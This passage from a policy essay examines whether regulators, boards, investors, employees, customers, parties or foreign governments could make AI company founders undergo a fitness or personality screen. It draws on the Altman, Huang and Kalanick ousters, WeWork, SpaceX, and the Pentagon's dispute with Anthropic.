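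The president would have less influence over a FINRA-style body, but the industry would have more. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded evaluation to the credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA limits the problem by having more public governors than industry ones, though critics worry that the public governors can come to side with the industry over time. It also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so few of them can provide much of its budget. A body for about five AI developers might get a fifth of its money from each, so a founder who threatened to withdraw would have a lot of influence over it.

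Nguyen and her colleagues propose funding the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the industry, and tying companies' funding to access so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. Both ideas would suit an owner test. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random so that companies cannot shop for lenient ones. Random assignment would also make it harder for an owner to befriend the examiner beforehand. Examiners could also serve long fixed terms, and leaders of both parties could share the appointments.

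The administration has considered a self-regulatory body but hasn't created one. A draft order for it circulated in the summer, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Trump has instead set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which had started a 120-day term by October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, have since agreed with the task force to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and to set standards for controlling AI and hold board reviews in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The auditors will monitor models, and a founder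 who controls the board can presumably disregard the findings of its review.

### Political misuse, entrenchment and exit

Political misuse is the most serious risk. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president who secretly gives one party early access to the best models before an election, or who blocks one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. It also points to the administration's long dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has designated a supply-chain risk. These are a political opponent's fears, and the think tank accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. But an owner test would give such a president another way to punish companies, because "unfit" is a vaguer charge than "failed the biological weapons test" and is directed at a person.

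Relying on records reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A government can prosecute an owner it dislikes, as Singapore's government prosecuted J.B. Jeyaretnam. It can also pardon one it likes, as Trump did in October 2025 with Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who had pleaded guilty to breaking anti-money-laundering law. After a pardon, a regulator could still consider the underlying conduct, but might have to ignore it if the rule counted only convictions.

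The Center for American Progress wants public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override for any restriction on a model. An owner test would need at least disclosure and judicial review. Nevada's bar on appeals may be tolerable for casinos, but it would be reckless for an industry that a president has strong reasons to control. It would also help to make the regulator prove its case in court before a founder lost any votes, as one of Anthropic's options would for restrictions on models. That would be slow, so the court might need power to suspend the votes for a few weeks in an emergency.

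Licences also tend to protect the companies that hold them. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that radio licences became a way to enrich incumbents and keep out rivals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports the same worry about the 2026 proposals, since large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up can't. An owner test would probably add little to this protection, because it covers a handful of people per company, and a threshold like Anthropic's would exempt small firms. It could even help newcomers a little by making an incumbent's founder easier to remove, though investors might dislike it for that reason.

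Founders might also move their companies to avoid a test. Musk moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, soon after a Delaware court cancelled his Tesla pay package. Such a move takes little more than paperwork and a shareholder vote, so a test that applied only to companies registered in the United States would encourage founders to register abroad. Moving researchers and data centres abroad is much harder, and American export controls could limit the chips available there.

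It would be better to make passing the test a condition of selling in a country. Hassabis proposes that his rules cover frontier models wherever developers make them, and an owner test could work the same way, so a founder who moved to Dubai would still have to pass it to sell to American customers. Casino owners already face something similar, since a refusal in one state can count against them in others. But losing market access is a weak threat to a founder who wants power more than revenue. Someone prepared to give up the American market could keep a powerful model for private use in a country without such a test, and only an agreement between governments or control over the supply of chips would constrain them.

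## Whether boards, investors, employees and customers could impose it

No American law lets a regulator assess the owners of an AI company, and Congress could take years to write one. In the meantime, even a founder with most of the votes depends on investors, employees and customers. Any of these groups could in principle refuse to cooperate until the founder agreed to a personality screen.

Three questions help to judge whether a group could impose screening on a leader. Would the leader lose something important by refusing? Does the group have a reason to use that leverage to demand screening instead of a lower price or a higher salary? Is the group independent of the leader, who could otherwise arrange the result?

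In 2023 and again in 2026, boards of directors with full power to dismiss the head of a major AI company parted with him partly because they doubted his candour, and both took him back within two weeks. Neither case involved a personality test, but they are the best available evidence of what might happen to a board that acted on a bad test result.

### OpenAI's four days without Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. They were his co-founder Ilya Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. These directors were about as independent as any in the industry. A non-profit controlled the company, so no shareholder could vote them out, and the three outsiders held no equity in it.

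Almost everyone else with leverage took Altman's side. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Although Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, it had no vote on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Four days after the dismissal he was set to return, and, as Stokel-Walker recounts, most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

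The employees probably had reasons besides money to revolt. Many admired Altman, and the board had told them almost nothing about why it fired him.

In October 2025, Sutskever testified for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that he had written a 52-page memo to the outside directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the evidence vanish. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly to Altman. Three directors had left earlier in 2023.

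These are one colleague's accusations. Sutskever conceded that much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the people it concerned. He also signed the employees' letter because he thought the company would fall apart otherwise.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and reported in March 2024. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, and found no sign that worries about product safety or OpenAI's finances had caused it. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but hastily, without warning important backers or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and restored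 his board seat.

The board might have done better if it had investigated first, lined up a successor and explained itself to the staff on the first day. A personality screen would have made that explanation harder, though, because few employees could judge a confidential score, whereas they can at least argue about whether someone lied to the board. Althaus and Baumann's modest version of the test keeps results private.

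### Nvidia's twelve days without Huang

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, whose chips are used to train most of the leading AI models, and ran it for 33 years without shares that carried extra votes. *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts his stake at about 3.58% in March 2026, with one vote per share. The fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock each held more than 7%. Nvidia's bylaws let the board remove the chief executive at any time and for any reason.

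On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence had linked Huang to a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. Some officials suspected her of working for China's Ministry of State Security. On 8 November Huang admitted an affair in a message to employees. The board opened an investigation but said it had confidence in him. Further allegations were then reported, including an affair with an executive who worked under him. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November and announced his departure the next day. Hanson notes in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* that no public evidence shows Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence. China has dismissed the allegations, and Huang says he doesn't believe the woman was a Chinese agent.

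Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation in its announcement. On 17 November Harvey Jones, whom the board had just made its first chairman, told analysts that Huang had disclosed personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, and that the board did not intend to reinstate him. The next day Jones told employees that the directors had also acted because of a "lack of candor", according to Tian (2026), in *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*.

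On 23 November the same directors voted unanimously to bring Huang back. Nvidia said they had met with him several times and were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. They had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that his return posed no risk to national security. The board's own investigation was not finished, and Nvidia promised to complete it.

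President Trump took credit for changing the directors' minds, telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do." He said he had spoken to the board directly and indirectly, and unnamed sources told Semafor that he had dialled into one of its meetings, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026). Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. He added that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

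Trump likes to take credit, and the directors had another strong reason to give way. Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value over the preceding weeks, according to *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026). Some of that loss may have come from the scandal rather than Huang's absence, but the shares rose by about a third in a day when he returned. Founders and investors had also campaigned for him, including Musk, who said he had signed a petition. Any of these pressures might have been enough, and nobody outside the boardroom can say which one was.

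The president's role differs from the others' because Nvidia needs his government's permission to export its best chips. A board can accept a lower share price much more easily than it can defy a president who can close a market to the company, so the apparent lack of motive may partly have been a lack of power.

Charles Elson, an expert on corporate governance, told Bomey that the affair showed "a total lack of backbone". Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale, who wrote the Fortune article with Tian, said the whole board should resign. In *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Peter Cohan of Babson College said Huang had now learned he could do anything he wanted.

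Kahn (2026), in *Incompetent or pragmatic?*, reports that other experts thought the board had little choice. In Nolan (2026), *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, the analyst Dan Ives says the same, though he had seen no chance of a comeback a week before it happened. Huang returned to a company with more checks than it had in October. Nvidia now has a separate chairman and a committee of independent directors for national security and export controls, and it is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to another board committee. If these bodies do their work, the company may be safer than before the scandal. But they will find it harder to act against Huang personally, because everyone has seen him return.

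Pressure on the directors explains their reversal better than their long friendships with Huang do. Huamani and Chan report that three of the ten directors joined in 1993, when Nvidia was founded, and a fourth in 1997, and that a fifth is chairman emeritus of the company's longtime law firm. But these same directors had let Huang go and publicly refused to have him back. Their ties to him did not change in the six days before they reversed themselves, but the pressure on them did.

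Both boards had better evidence than a screen would have given them. OpenAI's directors had a long memo and their own dealings with Altman, and Nvidia's had an admission. In the earlier invented example, only 300 of the 775 people who failed the screen (39%) were dangerous. Directors who could not keep a chief executive out after he admitted breaking the company's rules would struggle to do it with a failing result that is usually wrong.

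### A hearing and a lapsed clearance

Congress can compel people to testify, a power Nvidia's board lacked. Huang spent more than 11 hours with House members behind closed doors on 1 December and three hours before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He apologised to the senators and took responsibility for his mistakes. He said he now believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

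Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, ordered Nvidia to preserve its records, and other members wanted to subpoena its directors, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Wang's *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (2026) reports that a House Foreign Affairs Committee summary found that Huang and Nvidia's general counsel appeared to contradict each other on several points. The House had not released either transcript, so outsiders could not judge how serious the contradictions were.

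Senators had little interest in Huang's personality. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, saying that the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with" but about chip sales. The Republican Katie Britt came closest to assessing a trait when she suggested that his mistakes reflected arrogance more than naivety. Congress can question a chief executive but cannot dismiss one. During the hearing, Trump posted that Huang should be allowed to carry on if investigators found nothing important.

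Huang did lose one thing that depends on vetting, the security clearance that Hashim and colleagues mention, which gave him access to government laboratories, including sensitive nuclear information. On 25 November, CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* reported that he still had it, but by 4 December CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* cited three sources who said it had ended with his resignation and had not been restored. Huang had told House members that he did not know its status or category, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Huang held clearance allowing him access to US nuclear secrets until 2026*.

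Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright confirmed the loss of Huang's clearance on 4 December and called a new one "quite unlikely". Wright added that not all the facts were known and that no one had asked to restore it. So the clearance lapsed because Huang left his job, and officials have not found him unfit. Still, it is odd that the president vouched for Huang's return as no risk to national security while a member of his own cabinet doubts that Huang will get a clearance. Huang does not need one to run Nvidia.

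### Why Travis Kalanick didn't come back

Some founders are forced out for good. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer at the ride-hailing company Uber, wrote that its managers had ignored her complaints of sexual harassment. Investigations followed, and Uber dismissed more than 20 employees. In June five large investors, who together held about 40% of the votes, sent Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, a letter demanding that he resign immediately. He resigned within a day and never returned to the job.

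| Leader | Who pushed for the exit | Who wanted the leader back | Time out of the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, 2023 | Four of six directors | Nearly all the staff, Microsoft and other investors | Four days |
| Huang, 2026 | The other directors | The president, many investors and technology founders | Twelve days |
| Kalanick, 2017 | Investors with about 40% of the votes | About 1,000 of some 14,000 employees | For good |

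The people with money and votes continued to want Kalanick gone. Uber had lost about $2.8 billion in 2016 and would need more capital, which was hard to raise during a scandal. Customers were deleting the app. Investors could believe that Uber was worth more without its founder, whereas most investors in OpenAI and Nvidia believed the opposite about their companies. Uber's shares also did not yet trade on an exchange, so there was no daily price to frighten investors into changing their minds.

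Kalanick tried to keep some influence. He still had a seat on the board and the right to fill two others, which he used in September 2017 without consulting the other directors. Benchmark, the venture firm that had led the revolt, was already suing him over those seats. It accused him of hiding misconduct when investors granted him the seats, and he denied it. The dispute ended in January 2018 with a large investment by the Japanese company SoftBank, which came with an agreement to give every share one vote. Kalanick sold his shares and left the board at the end of 2019.

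Uber's investors took away both founder Travis Kalanick's job and his extra votes, which is about as much as anyone could expect screening to achieve. But they acted after months of public scandal, and mainly to save their investment. If Kalanick had been just as ruthless but Uber had been profitable, they would have had much less reason to remove him.

### Investors who object and investors who buy

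Investors have the most leverage when a company needs cash, even over a founder who controls the votes. Adam Neumann held a majority of the votes at WeWork, an office-rental company, when it tried to list its shares in 2019. Prospective buyers disliked its losses and his business dealings with the company, and the listing collapsed. WeWork was running out of money, so Neumann gave up the chief executive's job and most of his extra votes. His very generous settlement suggests that his votes were still worth a lot to the people who needed him out.

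AI developers need far more money than WeWork did, so their founders ought to be vulnerable to investor pressure too. SpaceX was a test of this. Before it listed its shares in June 2026, officials who invest for public pension funds wrote to object to the voting structure that keeps Musk in control. Pension funds are about as independent of a founder as an investor can be, and they invest for teachers and other public employees who will need their pensions decades from now.

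SpaceX kept the structure anyway, and the banks exercised their full option to buy extra shares. The objectors could refuse to buy, but there were other buyers. Funds that track a stock index also have to hold a company's shares once it joins the index, whatever their managers think of its charter.

The letter concerned votes and accountability. A proposal to examine Musk's character would have gone much further and might have had less support. A pension fund's managers can defend one vote per share as a general principle, but if they demanded a psychological report on a particular billionaire, they could be accused of using retirement money for political ends.

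A more hopeful argument is that big diversified investors should care about danger to everyone, because a catastrophe caused by a reckless founder would hurt their holdings across the economy. The reasoning is sound for a large enough catastrophe, but the same incentive can work in the opposite direction, as it did with Nvidia. According to Nolan, Huang's return lifted the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by about 5%. Diversified funds made money that day because a board had dropped its objections to a chief executive.

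Investors could still act together before a listing or a funding round, when the company wants money from all of them. If the ten largest buyers of new shares insisted on an independent assessment, a founder might find it easier to agree than to replace them. However, each buyer would be tempted to drop the demand in exchange for a larger allocation. The group would also have to agree in advance which results would make it refuse to invest, because an assessment would change very little if nobody intended to act on it.

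### What employees have used their leverage for

OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they could overrule a board within days. No investor achieved anything as quickly. Employees have this leverage because a few hundred researchers can be harder to replace than a few billion dollars of investment, and other companies will hire them immediately.

Employees used this leverage to restore a leader, and they still have the same motives. Those who hold shares get richer if the founder stays and the price rises. Employees also tend to join a company because they believe in its founder, which makes them a biased group to ask whether the founder is dangerous. Those who grow suspicious usually leave, which weakens the company a little but also removes the people most likely to have asked for a screen.

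Employees have successfully opposed company decisions. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. The demand was easy to state, and management could meet it without embarrassing anyone. A petition for the chief executive to take a personality test would be a much more personal attack, made by people who depend on that executive for promotion.

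More realistically, employees could supply evidence. They see how a leader treats someone who brings bad news, which would be useful in a records-based assessment. But companies can discourage them from talking. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to their shares. OpenAI dropped the provision and released former employees from it. An investor or director who wanted honest references on a founder would first have to check for such agreements.

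Employees will probably have less leverage as AI takes over their work. A founder whose AI systems did most of the research might let 700 employees walk out and carry on without them. Employees who want a rule about assessing leaders would do better to ask for it soon and get it written into the charter, because management will have less reason to keep a promise once employees are easy to replace.

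### The Pentagon as a customer

Most customers have hardly any leverage over an AI founder. Each provides a small part of the company's revenue, and few would give up the best model over its owner's character. Large banks already ask their suppliers who owns them, mainly to comply with rules on sanctions and money laundering. They could also ask whether an independent body has assessed the controlling owner. Asking would take little effort, but an owner could answer "no" and probably keep the contract.

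A government differs from other customers in how much it can hurt a supplier. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In 2026, the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had mainly intended for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. The label does more damage than losing one contract because it also pushes defence contractors to stop using the company's products in their military work.

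Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Next Web reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

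The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The concern has some merit, because a supplier that can alter a model after the army has come to rely on it has some power over the army. The case for screening founders is similar, since how dangerous that ability is depends on who has it. But the government based its conclusion on a dispute over contract terms, and nobody examined the people who run Anthropic.

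The Pentagon has plenty of leverage and does not depend on any founder, but it had the wrong motive. It wanted fewer limits on how it could use the models, so a founder with no scruples about surveillance would have suited it better than one who objected. If a customer with these priorities screened founders for personality, it might well favour compliant founders over decent ones.

The Pentagon also answers to a president it cannot examine. It could require a personality assessment of the owner for every large AI contract, much as it already requires clearances for the people who run companies doing classified work. But the founders who complied would then supply powerful AI to a president who had never taken such a test and who could tell the Pentagon to waive the requirement for a friend.

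### Parties and other governments

A political party can occasionally push even a sitting president to give up re-election. After Joe Biden debated badly in June 2024, many Democrats doubted that he was fit for another term at 81. When an interviewer asked whether he would take an independent cognitive test and publish the result, Biden replied that he had a cognitive test every day in his job. He withdrew from the race on 21 July, after donors held back money and senior colleagues urged him to step aside.

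The Democratic Party had leverage because Biden still needed its money and its campaigners. It acted because it feared losing the election, and it might have ignored the same doubts about a candidate who was ten points ahead. It also did nothing about his remaining six months in office, when he kept sole authority over nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, the Republican National Committee had chosen Donald Trump's daughter-in-law as its co-chair, a family tie that left the party in no position to examine him.

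Governments could agree to examine each other's leaders. Each has reason to fear a reckless ruler in a rival country with powerful AI, and each is independent of the foreign leader, though hardly impartial. But a head of state would have to sign the treaty and submit to it, and no president is likely to let a rival's psychologists write a report that the rival could also use as intelligence. Inspectors have counted missiles under arms-control treaties, but they have never interviewed the leaders who can order a launch.

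The closest thing to such an agreement is the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, which covers crimes and gives heads of state no immunity. About 125 countries have joined the court, but the United States, Russia and China have not. In March 2023 it issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest him when he visited in September 2024, although it was obliged to. Police in the Philippines arrested Rodrigo Duterte, the country's former president, in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague, but by then he had been out of office for almost three years and his family had fallen out with his successor.
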